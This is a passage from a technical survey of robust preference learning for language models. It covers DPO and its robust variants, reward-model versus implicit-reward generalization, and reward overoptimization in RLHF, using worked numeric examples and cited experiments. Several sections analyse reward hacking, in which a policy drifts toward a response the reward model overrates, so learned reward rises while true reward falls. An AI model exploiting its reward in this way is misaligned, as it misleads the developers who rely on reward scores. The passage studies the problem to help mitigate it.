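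TPO requires modest extra computation. On Llama-3.2-1B with two H100 GPUs, the full method added about 15 minutes to a training run, about 10 of which were spent searching for harmful prompt changes.

### When the policy can fit every comparison

In the running example, annotators disagreed about A and B, so no policy can fit all their labels and the best gap is finite. With only one label per pair, there is no finite best gap, because the loss −log σ(m) keeps falling as m grows.

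Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, assume that no response appears in more than one comparison and that the policy can set the probability of each response freely. They show that every global optimum of the DPO loss then has an infinite gap on every comparison and gives every rejected response a probability of zero. The preferred responses only need a probability above zero, and the remaining probability can go to responses that appear nowhere in the data.

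Suppose that a single annotator preferred A to B, the reference policy is uniform over A, B and C, and β = 1. A policy that gives A 90% and B and C 5% each has a DPO loss of 0.054. A policy that gives A 1%, B 0.0001% and C the rest has a loss of 0.0001, because it makes A 10,000 times as likely as B. Earlier, policies that differed on C had the same loss, but here the policy that nearly always produces C has a much lower loss than the sensible one.

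A larger β does not prevent this, because β only multiplies the log-ratio and the loss still approaches zero as the rejected response's probability does. Fisch and colleagues observe that β can slow convergence to such a solution but does not change where training converges.

They also show how training can move in that direction, using a policy that ignores word order and has one adjustable score per token. If two ten-token answers differ only in that the preferred one contains "yes" where the rejected one contains "no", each DPO step raises the score of "yes", lowers that of "no" and leaves the scores of the nine shared tokens unchanged. An answer that repeats "yes" ten times gains ten times as much from each step as the preferred answer, before normalization, and eventually has nearly all the probability. For this kind of policy, Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the preferred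 answer's probability never rises during training. The decline is fastest when the two answers are similar.

Real language models share parameters across responses and track word order, and developers stop training long before any gap becomes infinite. The optimum therefore shows which way training pushes a model, and the model may never get near it. But Fisch and colleagues point out that preference data usually have one or a few labels per pair, while policies have billions of parameters, so the assumptions are not far-fetched.

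This is a form of overoptimization. The implicit reward plays the role of the learned reward, and its gaps keep growing while the policy's responses may get worse. According to Fisch and colleagues, Rafailov and others had shown in 2024 that some minima of the DPO loss give positive probability to responses outside the data. Fisch and colleagues added that the preferred responses can end up with almost no probability. Other researchers had by then observed preferred responses losing probability in real DPO training. Jian and Yang cite work from 2025 and 2026 on this displacement of probability and on the related problem that the DPO loss does not determine the probabilities of individual responses.

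Xu and colleagues' results fit the pattern, as their 8B DPO model's instruction-following score fell from 62 to 53 between the second and fourth pass through the data. They trained KLDPO at that size for only two passes, so the comparison does not show whether KLDPO would have prevented the later decline.

### Why reweighting leaves the optimum in place

If a policy can fit every comparison, reweighting the comparisons cannot change the end result of training. The robust loss is a weighted average of the losses on individual comparisons, so it cannot exceed the largest one. As all these losses approach zero, the robust loss also approaches zero, which is the lower bound for every loss.

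The converse also holds. Because the ambiguity set includes the training distribution, a robust loss near zero means that the ordinary average loss is near zero too. Since the data set is finite and the losses are non-negative, every loss must then be close to zero. Ordinary and robust DPO therefore have the same optima at any radius, for KL, chi-squared and restricted total-variation sets. These optima still include policies that put nearly all their probability on C.

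Reweighting still makes the policy fit hard comparisons sooner, which can matter a great deal if training stops early. It also changes the optimum when annotators give conflicting labels for the same pair, as in the 80 to 20 example, because the policy then can't bring every loss to zero.

WDPO's penalty fades in the same way. Its factor σ(−m)² shrinks exponentially as the gap grows, so the penalty disappears unless the gap's sensitivity to the embeddings grows just as fast. The embedding approximation loses a protection against large gaps that an exact Wasserstein set would provide if it could flip labels at a finite transport distance, because the loss from a flipped label increases with the gap.

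Xu and colleagues prove that the estimated policy parameters converge, though more slowly than the known rate for ordinary DPO, under two conditions that exclude this situation. The parameters must stay within a fixed bound, which keeps every gap finite. The comparisons must also cover every direction in which the features of two responses can differ, under every distribution in the ambiguity set. A data set that has no information about C fails the second condition if C has features of its own.

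A reward model that fits all its comparisons has the same problem. Its losses approach zero together, so the worst-case weights of the previous section do not change its optimum. Early stopping or regularization can keep its scores finite, but the protection then comes from those measures rather than the ambiguity set.

One advantage of the two-stage route here is that the reward model's finite scores determine the probability of every response, including C, though the model may still overrate C. Fisch and colleagues use such scores by training the policy to match the differences between them instead of the raw labels.

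### Why uncertain labels keep the gap finite

Letting labels flip changes the optimum itself. In TPO's loss, a larger gap lowers the first term, −log σ(m), but raises the second, ρ · m. Jian and Yang prove that the best gap is

m* = log((1 − ρ)/ρ) for a label radius ρ between 0 and ½,

and zero for any larger radius. At ρ = 0 the formula has no finite value, and the gap grows without limit as in ordinary DPO. A radius of 0.05 gives a best gap of 2.94, and a radius of 0.2 gives 1.39, the same as the 80 to 20 split. The worst case in effect supplies the disagreement that a single label cannot express.

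DPO-PRO does this only with soft or smoothed labels. Smoothing with ε = 0.05 already limits the best gap to 2.94. Adding a chi-squared radius of 0.1 lowers the worst-case label probability from 0.95 to 0.88 and the best gap to 2.00.

For a flexible policy, most of TPO's lasting effect comes from the label part. Once every comparison reaches the same best gap, they all have the same loss, so changing the group weights has no further effect. All pairs also get the same target, whether nearly everyone would agree with the label or only a slim majority would, because a single label per pair doesn't show how many people would agree with it.

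The limits in Jian and Yang's leaderboard experiments were very loose. Their best setting for the 8B model used a label radius of 0.005, which corresponds to a gap of 5.3. With β = 0.1, a comparison reaches that limit only when training has multiplied the preferred response's odds against the rejected one by about 10²³. One pass through the data may not take most comparisons that far. The scores also show no clear dependence on this radius. The 8B model averaged 42.4 with no label protection, 43.0 at a radius of 0.005 and 42.1 at 0.01.

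A finite gap stops training from pushing the rejected response's probability toward zero. As in ordinary DPO, though, it fixes only the ratio of A's probability to B's, not the probability of C. A policy could put most of its probability on C, and preference accuracy, the measure in Jian and Yang's main experiment, would not show it.

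## When the two robust routes give the same policy

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that the two-stage and direct routes have the same optimal policies if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) include this equivalence in a broader comparison of the two routes, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. Both proofs concern ordinary losses, but the result extends to robust losses with one extra step.

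### Extending the equivalence to robust losses

Suppose that the reward class (the functions the reward model can represent) matches the policy class (the policies that training can reach). This means that for every reward function r in the reward class, some policy π in the policy class satisfies

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + c(x),

where c(x) can be any constant for each prompt, and that every policy in the class corresponds to some r in this way. Neither class has to contain the true reward or the best policy. The argument then has four steps:

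1. **Each comparison has the same loss.** The constant c(x) cancels, as it did in the derivation of DPO. The reward gap for r therefore equals the implicit reward gap for π, and the reward-model loss equals the DPO loss.
2. **The robust losses are equal.** If the losses agree on every comparison, their averages agree under every distribution Q. The largest average over the ambiguity set is then also the same, provided both routes use the same set and radius.
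3. **The minimizers correspond.** A reward function minimizes the robust loss exactly when its matching policy does.
4. **Reinforcement learning recovers the matching policy.** Let r̂ be a minimizer and π̂ its matching policy. The best policy for r̂ is proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂/β), which equals π̂ · exp(c(x)/β). The last factor is the same for every response to a prompt, so normalizing removes it and leaves π̂.

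Only the second step is new, since ordinary training is the case where the ambiguity set has a single member. The step works for any distance between distributions, and for ambiguity sets that allow flipped labels, because the loss of a flipped label depends on the same gap. WDPO's gradient penalty is an exception because it depends on how scores vary in the space between the embeddings of real tokens, where two models that agree on every actual response may differ.

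In the running example, robust reward training at a total-variation radius of 0.1 produced a reward gap of 0.85 between A and B. With β = 1, reinforcement learning turns this gap into odds of 7 to 3 in favor of A. Robust DPO minimizes the same function of its implicit reward gap, so it also reaches 7 to 3.

The equivalence does not determine the probability of C, because C appears in neither robust loss. The two routes have the same set of optima, but if there is more than one, the optimum each route finds depends on the details of training. The argument also holds only if a minimizer exists, and none exists when single labels push the gaps toward infinity.

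Making the reinforcement learning stage robust to the mix of prompts would not change the result. The policy π̂ is the best response to r̂ on each prompt separately, so it remains best under any mix.

### When one class is too small

In practice, the reward model class and the policy class rarely match. Shi and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2022 work on instruction following used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with 175 billion. Their own analysis compares the two routes under ordinary training, with unlimited data and exact optimization. They define a policy's value as the average true reward it earns minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy.

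| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the best policy** | Both routes are optimal | The direct route does at least as well |
| **Policy class does not** | The two-stage route does at least as well | Either can win; they tie if the classes match |

Both one-sided results hold because one of the models is unrestricted. If the reward model is unrestricted, it learns the true reward, and reinforcement learning then finds the best available policy. If the policy is unrestricted, DPO reaches the best policy directly, without losing information through a reward model.

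Shi and colleagues use an example with three responses, D, E and F, to show that the gaps can be real. D and E are equally good, F is worse, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The restricted policy gives each response a score that determines its probability, but F's score must be the average of D's and E's. The policy can therefore make F less likely only by favoring D over E or E over D.

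DPO does not do this. Annotators split evenly between D and E, and any change that improves the fit to comparisons of D with F worsens the fit to comparisons of E with F by at least as much, so DPO stays at the reference policy. Reinforcement learning on the true reward favors one of the two good responses over the other. If D and E are worth 12 and F is worth 0, with β = 1 and a limit of 4 on the log-odds between D and E, it puts 87% on one of the good responses and 12% on F. The value is 9.9, compared with 8.0 for DPO. Online DPO, which gathers new comparisons of the policy's own responses during training, also ends at the reference policy here.

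If the same restriction applies to the reward model instead, the order reverses. The reward model then gives all three responses the same score, and the two-stage route stays at 8.0. An unrestricted DPO policy reaches the optimum, 11.6.

When both classes are too small, which route does better can depend on luck. In another of these examples, D and E are worth 1, β = 0.1, and the reward model can represent only one reward function, which wrongly favors D over E. The resulting policy still scores 0.73, compared with 0.67 for DPO's policy, because it produces F less often. If the classes match, the two routes perform equally well, but online DPO can outperform both.

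### The one-sided guarantees under robust losses

The one-sided guarantees do not hold under robust training, because even an unrestricted model no longer recovers the true reward or the best policy. Robust training shrinks reward gaps by design, so the model might, for example, learn preference odds of 7 to 3 when the true odds are 4 to 1.

A new set of comparisons for D, E and F shows that the order can reverse. Suppose 80% of the comparisons are between D and F, and D wins 90% of them. The rest are between E and F, and E wins 60% of them. The true rewards are then 2.20 for D, 0.41 for E and 0 for F. Let β = 1 and the total-variation radius be 0.25. The restricted class again forces F's score to be the average of D's and E's scores, but this time there is no limit on the log-odds.

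The worst case weakens D's clear advantage first. An unrestricted robust model gives D and E the same score, 0.36 above F. A restricted one puts D 0.20 above F and E 0.20 below F. The table shows the value of each resulting policy under the true rewards, compared with 0.868 for the reference policy.

| Restricted class | Training | Two-stage route | Direct route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Ordinary | 1.265 | 1.263 |
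| Policy | Robust | 0.868 | 0.979 |
| Reward | Ordinary | 1.263 | 1.344 |
| Reward | Robust | 0.979 | 0.952 |

Robust training reverses the winner in both cases. With a restricted policy, the two-stage route stays at the reference policy. Its reward model ranks D and E equally, so favoring one of them gains too little to offset the KL penalty. All the robust values are below the ordinary ones because the calculation assumes preferences do not shift after training.

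A narrower guarantee still holds when future preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and exactly match the worst case that an unrestricted reward model was trained against. The reward model has then learned the true reward for those preferences, so exact reinforcement learning finds the best policy in the class. The same reasoning supports robust DPO when the policy is unrestricted. For any other shift, neither route has a proven advantage.

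### Why weights matter more for a restricted policy

Reweighting the comparisons does not change the DPO optimum if the policy can fit every comparison, but it can change it if the policy is restricted. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove that DPO picks the implicit reward closest to the true one, weighting each pair of responses by how often annotators compared it. An exact fit is closest under any weights, but a restricted policy cannot fit every comparison exactly, so the weights determine which ones it fits more closely.

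The compromise can be worse than no training. In their example, E is the best response, D is second and F is worst, but most comparisons are between D and F. The policy's score for F must again be halfway between its scores for D and E, so raising D to fit the common comparisons forces E down. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for E, D and F, β = 1, and 90% of comparisons between D and F and 5% for each other pair, DPO raises D's probability from 33% to 54% and cuts E's to 16%. The average reward drops from 1 to 0.87, even though the labels are accurate and unlimited.

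Robust DPO would limit the damage here. Once the policy starts to favor D, the comparisons in which E beat D have the highest losses, so the worst-case distribution gives them more weight. At any total-variation radius above about 0.11, this keeps the policy at the reference, but it does not move the policy toward E, the right direction. Gopalan and colleagues instead propose AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the DPO loss so that training can account for rewards the policy cannot represent. They report that it consistently beat DPO at matching held-out human preferences.

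### Learning a simple reward from limited data

Even when both classes contain the truth, one route may need more data. Shi and colleagues study responses of two tokens, a followed by b, where the true reward for the first token depends on only k of its d features. A reward model scores the finished response, so for the first token it needs to learn only those k weights.

A policy has to choose the first token before it knows the second. Its optimal probabilities satisfy

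π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp((r(a) + v(a))/β),

where v(a) is a value function, which summarizes how much reward the reference policy's continuations of a would earn. Even if r(a) depends on a few features, v(a) can depend on all of them. The implicit reward in DPO has to encode both.

Shi and colleagues measure error as the average squared mistake in the reward gaps of the training comparisons. With n comparisons, the reward model's error is at most of order k log d / n, while DPO's is of order d/n. For d = 1,000 and k = 50, the first is about a third of the second, ignoring constants. Here k is 5% of d, which is realistic, since Shi and colleagues cite work in which a good reward model needed only 4.2% to 7.5% of its features.

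The theorem depends on a specially built task. In its data, the second token always repeats the first, and the features are chosen to make v(a) depend on many of them. Training also receives the correct weights for the second token in advance. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) object that the result requires nonstandard reward models and an estimation method tailored to a specific true reward.

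The better rate also requires a reward model limited to k nonzero weights, and finding the best such model is computationally hard in general. A more practical method, which penalizes the total size of the weights, has a guaranteed error of order √(k log d / n). The lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least of order d² log d, and at that size the practical method's guarantee is weaker than the d/n that DPO achieves. The theorem therefore proves an advantage for an idealized reward model but not for ordinary reward-model training, which does not encourage sparse weights.

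The proof also does not cover robust losses. A total-variation worst case can put much of its weight on a few comparisons, which leaves less data to average over. It is an open question whether a sparse reward model would keep its advantage under those conditions.

### Experiments with GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, using prompts and comparisons from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They used an existing reward model for harmlessness as the true reward. They restricted policies by freezing the first half of the layers, and reward models by training only the last block and the scoring layer. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

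The results matched the theory. The two-stage route beat online DPO with a restricted policy and the true reward. Online DPO won with a full policy and a restricted reward model, and also when both were restricted, which the paper attributes to the weak reward model. When neither was restricted, the two-stage route pulled ahead as the rewards were scaled up from 0.4 to 4 times their original size.

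The wins for DPO are weaker evidence than they seem because part of its advantage may come from better data. Online DPO received exact preference probabilities from the true reward for its own new responses, while the restricted reward model learned from a fixed data set. The experiments also compared only ordinary losses, so they do not show how a robust loss would affect either route.

Another experiment varied the amount of data from 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, labeled for either safety or overall quality. As the data shrank, separate reward models did better than DPO's implicit rewards on both kinds of label. This is the direction the sparse-reward theorem predicts, but the result does not show that sparsity was the cause.

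### How explicit and implicit rewards generalize

Developers can also use a DPO-trained policy as a reward model by scoring responses with its implicit reward. Comparing the policy with an explicit reward model, which has its own scoring layer, shows how well each route's learned preferences generalize to new responses.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, training explicit and implicit reward models on three preference data sets with Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments on held-out comparisons from the training data set, and in more than 90% on other data sets. Across five kinds of shift, the implicit reward's accuracy fell by 3% on average and 7% at most.

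The difference affected later training. Lin and colleagues used each reward model to label new responses from a Gemma-2B policy, then trained the policy on those labels. Both runs started from the same DPO policy, which had a 10.1% win rate against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval benchmark. After two rounds, the win rate was 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with implicit rewards.

Razin and colleagues later found that the result depends on the kind of shift. They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either general chat (UltraFeedback) or mathematics (RewardMATH). The table gives average accuracy in percent.

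| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same data set | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same data set | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics test | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Explicit reward models did better when the wording changed but the meaning stayed similar, while implicit ones did better by almost 10 points when models trained on chat were tested on mathematics and code. The two studies' results differ on held-out data from the same source as the training data, where Lin and colleagues found no clear winner and Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points for chat. Differences in their models and training settings may explain part of this discrepancy.

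The sensitivity to wording comes from how each model computes its score. An explicit model applies its scoring layer to an internal representation of the whole response. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so training that raises the score of one tends to raise the score of the other. An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising the probability of one word can lower that of a synonym in the same position.

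In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. When tested on paraphrases, the explicit models were still right 100% of the time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

Swamy and colleagues explain the advantage of the two-stage route differently. They argue that on many tasks, recognizing a good response is easier than producing one. A simple reward model is then easier to learn than a good policy, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Razin and colleagues tested whether this could explain the poor accuracy of implicit rewards. Their task was to find a path through a graph that visits every point exactly once and returns to the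 start. The implicit models identified valid paths in 99.3% of test comparisons and the explicit models in 98.0%, but the implicit models generated no valid paths. Difficulty in producing answers therefore does not explain why implicit rewards rank them poorly, though it may still explain why some DPO policies perform worse.

These findings are compatible with the equivalence, which holds between exact optima and does not determine which optimum training finds. Razin and colleagues prove that implicit and explicit reward models can generalize differently in a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed internal representations. Both models fit the training comparisons perfectly, but on tokens absent from training, the implicit model stays at 50% accuracy, while the explicit model can rank them correctly if the representations are informative.

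Reweighting the original pairs would not close this gap. In the paraphrase experiment, the implicit models already ranked all of those pairs correctly, so even the worst-case weighting would reveal little error. A Wasserstein set would help only if it included distributions containing the paraphrases.

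## How reinforcement learning can undo robust reward training

Robust reward training protects the reward model's predictions about the comparisons that developers have collected. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model to score the policy's own responses, and moves the policy toward the highest-scoring ones. Some of these responses are unlike anything in the data. The two-stage approach can therefore lose its protection during reinforcement learning, even if the reward model has reached the lowest possible robust loss.

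### What the policy does with an untested response

In the running example, robust training at a total-variation radius of 0.1 gives A a score of 0.85 and B a score of 0. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives C, which nobody compared, a score of 3. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the best policy chooses C with probability

π(C) = e³ / (e³ + e^0.85 + e⁰) ≈ 20.1 / 23.4 ≈ 86%.

A gets 10% and B gets 4%. Under ordinary reward training, which scores A at 1.39, C would get 80%. Robust training makes the outcome slightly worse because it shrinks the one correct preference and leaves the error unchanged. At a radius of 0.3, where the gap between A and B disappears, C gets 91%.

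If the true rewards are 1.39 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C, optimizing the robust scores causes severe overoptimization. Moving from the reference policy to the best policy for those scores raises the average learned reward from 1.28 to 2.66 but lowers the average true reward from 0.13 to −0.72.

The error could shrink along with the gap if the reward model overrates C because C has even more of some feature that separates A from B, such as length. If C's score fell in the same proportion as A's, to 1.83, the policy would choose C 65% of the time. But ordinary training with β raised to 1.64 would give the same policy, and nothing in the robust loss makes C's score fall.

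A larger radius does not help, because KL, chi-squared and restricted total-variation sets never include C, which has zero probability in the data. Since the new policy produces C, its KL divergence from the data is infinite. Unrestricted total variation would allow new responses, but the policy's responses are 0.86 away from those in the data, far beyond the radius at which robust training removes the preference for A.

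Policy optimization also differs from most other distribution shifts because it searches for high scores. Even if a reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses average out to zero, optimization moves the policy toward the responses that the reward model overrates. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, has the same problem even though it doesn't train the policy. With n = 8 and a uniform policy, C appears among the eight draws 96% of the time, and it is then selected regardless of how the reward model scores A and B.

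### Measurements of overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard early measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' outputs.

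The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the learned score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, they fitted the gold score with

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance.

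In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not raise the peak. It acted like early stopping, so the policy moved less far along the same curve. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds more generally, it limits what robust reward training can achieve by shrinking reward gaps, because shrinking them all uniformly is equivalent to increasing the penalty's weight, β.

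Shrinkage can even make selection less effective. In a simple model that Gao and colleagues consider, the learned score equals the true reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the learned score is a gain in true reward. Suppose robust training shrinks the true differences to 61% of their size, as it does for A and B, but leaves the noise on unfamiliar responses unchanged. The same amount of selection then yields a 26% smaller gain in true reward. The model still predicts that true reward never falls with more selection, so the decline that Gao and colleagues observed must have another cause, such as errors that grow on unusual responses.

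Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, located some of those errors. They collected the responses that policies produced during reinforcement learning and classed a response as unsupported if it contained any token to which a language model trained on the reward model's data gave no probability in that context. They then paired each response with one from the initial policy and checked whether the reward model agreed with a gold model about which was better. The two models agreed 75.9% of the time for supported responses and 58.1% for unsupported ones, and the share of unsupported responses grew as training went on. The paper's remedy, BSPO, assigns unsupported tokens the lowest possible value during policy training.

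In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) made the most recent measurement of how much true reward a given amount of data can support. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. For each reward model, they varied the strength of optimization and recorded the highest gold reward. They optimized by best-of-n sampling and by exactly reweighting sampled responses by their scores, without reinforcement learning.

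The peak grew very slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, though a plain logarithm explained 99.0%. Aouad and colleagues also derive the pattern from a model in which true rewards are normally distributed and independent across responses. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

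σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%. Moving the policy further than the data support brings no additional gain.

In this model, a response that nobody compared has the same expected reward as an average response. If a reward model followed that rule and gave C the average of A's and B's scores, 0.42, the policy would choose C 31% of the time instead of 86%. Real reward models instead score new responses by their resemblance to old ones, which is often useful. Still, the rule shows that the damage in the example comes from confidence about C, which reweighting comparisons of A and B does not address.

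None of these three studies trained its reward models with a distributionally robust loss. They show how the problem arises under ordinary training, but not how much a robust reward model would delay or worsen it.

### Reweighting prompts during reinforcement learning

Developers can also train the policy against a worst case, as Mandal and colleagues do for the mix of prompts. Each step follows the pattern of their robust reward training. The current policy generates one response to each of n prompts, and each response's value is its learned score minus β times its log-ratio to the reference policy. The worst-case weights minimize the weighted average of these values, and the policy update then raises that average.

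Their theory uses natural policy gradient, which adjusts each update for how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. Their experiments instead use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. They tried applying the weights to PPO's loss and to its rewards and advantages, where an advantage is how much better a response did than expected. Weighting the rewards and advantages worked slightly better. They used the same radius for the reward model and the policy.

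The learned scores stay fixed, so a policy that reaches the highest average value on every prompt remains optimal under any mix of prompts. In the example, that policy still chooses C 86% of the time.

The robust objective can have other optima because the worst case may give some prompts no weight. Suppose a second prompt, equally common, has the same scores for A and B, but the reward model correctly gives its third response −1. The best achievable value is 2.05 on the prompt with the error and 0.21 on the other. At a radius of 0.5, the worst case puts all the weight on the second prompt. The robust objective is then the same whether the policy exploits the error on the first prompt or stays at the reference there, where its value is 1.28. Prompt reweighting can therefore slow exploitation, but it would equally slow real improvement on a prompt where a high score was deserved.

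Which prompts count as hard is partly arbitrary. A reward model could add 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt without changing its loss or the best policy, but the worst-case objective would then give that prompt less weight because its rewards are higher. Measuring the policy's improvement over the reference policy on each prompt would remove this problem. The algorithm also scores only one response per prompt, so a prompt can gain weight because the policy happened to write a poor response.

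Prompt reweighting is more clearly useful when the policy is limited. Suppose the policy must use the same probability of a long answer on two types of prompt. On the first type, which makes up 70% of the data, a long answer scores 2 and a short one 0. On the second type, the scores are reversed. The reference policy chooses each length half the time, and β = 1. Ordinary training settles on 69% long answers, with a value of 1.31 on the common type and 0.55 on the rare one. With a radius of 0.2, robust training stays at 50% and gets 1.00 on both. Similar effects are possible in a real language model because it shares its parameters across prompts and trains for a limited time. These effects protect users whose prompts are rare, but not users who receive C.

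Mandal and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges quickly to a policy with nearly the highest robust value. Their proof assumes that every prompt in a batch keeps at least a fixed positive weight. The worst case for total variation generally breaks this assumption once the radius reaches 1/n, because it removes all weight from the prompt with the highest value. The theorem also defines value using the learned reward, so it does not account for errors in the scores.

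### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

Protecting against a mistaken score for C requires taking the worst case over the scores themselves. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) consider, for each prompt, every set of scores whose absolute differences from the learned scores add up to at most a budget δ. They start from a Wasserstein set of distributions over reward functions, but prove that only each response's average reward matters.

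The usual approach maximizes the robust value. Against a given policy, the worst case spends the whole budget on lowering the score of the policy's most likely response, so the robust value is

average learned score − δ · (highest probability of any response).

The penalty depends on how concentrated the policy is, not on which response it favors. Wang and colleagues argue that this is too cautious and minimize regret instead. Regret is the best policy's reward under a given set of scores minus the chosen policy's reward under the same scores.

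For regret, the worst case raises a score. It adds the whole budget to the single response with the highest value of

learned score − δ · (the policy's probability of that response).

The worst case raises the score of a response that scores well but that the policy rarely chooses, so the policy would miss most of the additional reward. In the running example with δ = 5, if the policy always chooses C, the worst case raises A's score to 5.85 and the regret is 2.85. If the policy is uniform, the worst case raises C's score to 8 and the regret is 5.05.

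Minimizing the worst-case regret leads to a policy that chooses C 83% of the time and A 17%. Maximizing the robust value leads to the uniform policy. (Neither calculation includes a KL penalty, which Wang and colleagues leave out of their method.) The better choice depends on what C is really worth:

| True reward of C | Value-robust policy | Regret-robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.13 | −0.60 |
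| 3 | 1.46 | 2.73 |

The table shows average true rewards, with A worth 1.39 and B worth 0. Both sets of true rewards lie within the budget. The regret-robust policy does much better if the reward model is right to rank C first and much worse if it is wrong. Guarding against regret therefore protects poorly against a single badly overrated response, which is the failure in this example.

Wang and colleagues prove a general version of the favorable case. If the learned scores rank all responses correctly, the regret-robust policy earns at least as much true reward as the value-robust one. But with a correct ranking, a policy that always chose the top response would earn the most true reward, so neither kind of hedging would help. The theorem therefore applies only when caution is unnecessary, and does not cover the wrong rankings for which developers need it.

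### From the theory to a training bonus

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so Wang and colleagues estimate the worst case from samples. They build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws a group of responses to each prompt and normalizes each score by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Their method adds a bonus to the learned scores before they are normalized. The simple "hard" version gives the whole bonus to the response with the highest score after subtracting the budget times that response's share of the group's total probability.

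The "soft" version spreads the bonus. For a group of G responses with scores r and probability shares p, response k receives

δ · G · e_k / Σ (e_j / p_j), where e_k = exp((r_k − δ·p_k)/τ)

and the temperature τ controls how evenly the bonus is spread. The bonus is larger for responses with high scores and low probability. It encourages the policy to keep several promising responses in play, whereas uncertainty penalties lower the scores of unfamiliar responses. A rare response with an inflated score, like C, would be among the first to benefit.

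Wang and colleagues also let the budget grow in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy, since the reward model is likely to be less accurate further away.

Taken literally, the formula makes the soft bonus very sensitive to uneven probabilities. With a budget of 40 and a temperature of 2, two equally likely responses with equal scores each get a bonus of 20. If their log-probabilities instead differ by 10, which can easily happen with responses of a hundred tokens, the less likely one gets 0.004 and the other almost nothing, so the method is nearly the same as GRPO for that group.

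### How the regret bonus performed

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on prompts from HH-RLHF. The learned reward came from a model with about 184 million parameters, which they had fine-tuned on 20,000 comparisons that a separate gold reward model labeled. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of held-out pairs. Each method ran for 300 updates with five random seeds and no KL penalty.

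The baselines included PPO, GRPO, BSPO and two ensembles of reward models. One ensemble averages its members' scores, and the other also subtracts a penalty for disagreement. InfoRM subtracts a penalty based on a compressed representation of the response. The table shows each method's highest gold reward, measured as improvement over the initial policy, and the learned reward and KL divergence at that point.

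| Method | Peak gold reward | Learned reward at peak | KL at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-robust, soft bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret-robust, hard bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |
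| Value-robust | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

The value-robust method came last, well below PPO and GRPO without robustness. This supports the argument that protecting worst-case value can be too cautious when the reward model ranks most responses correctly. The regret-robust method beat GRPO by 0.16, but only with the soft bonus and the growing budget. The hard version, which follows the theory's worst case most directly, did slightly worse than both PPO and GRPO.

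Tuning may account for part of the advantage. Wang and colleagues tried 20 combinations of temperature and budget growth for the best version, but list one setting each for the ensemble penalty, BSPO and InfoRM. To match the peak figures, a developer would also need to know when the gold reward is highest, which in practice requires fresh human judgments or a better reward model. A gold model in the same architectural family as the learned reward model may also share some of its mistakes.

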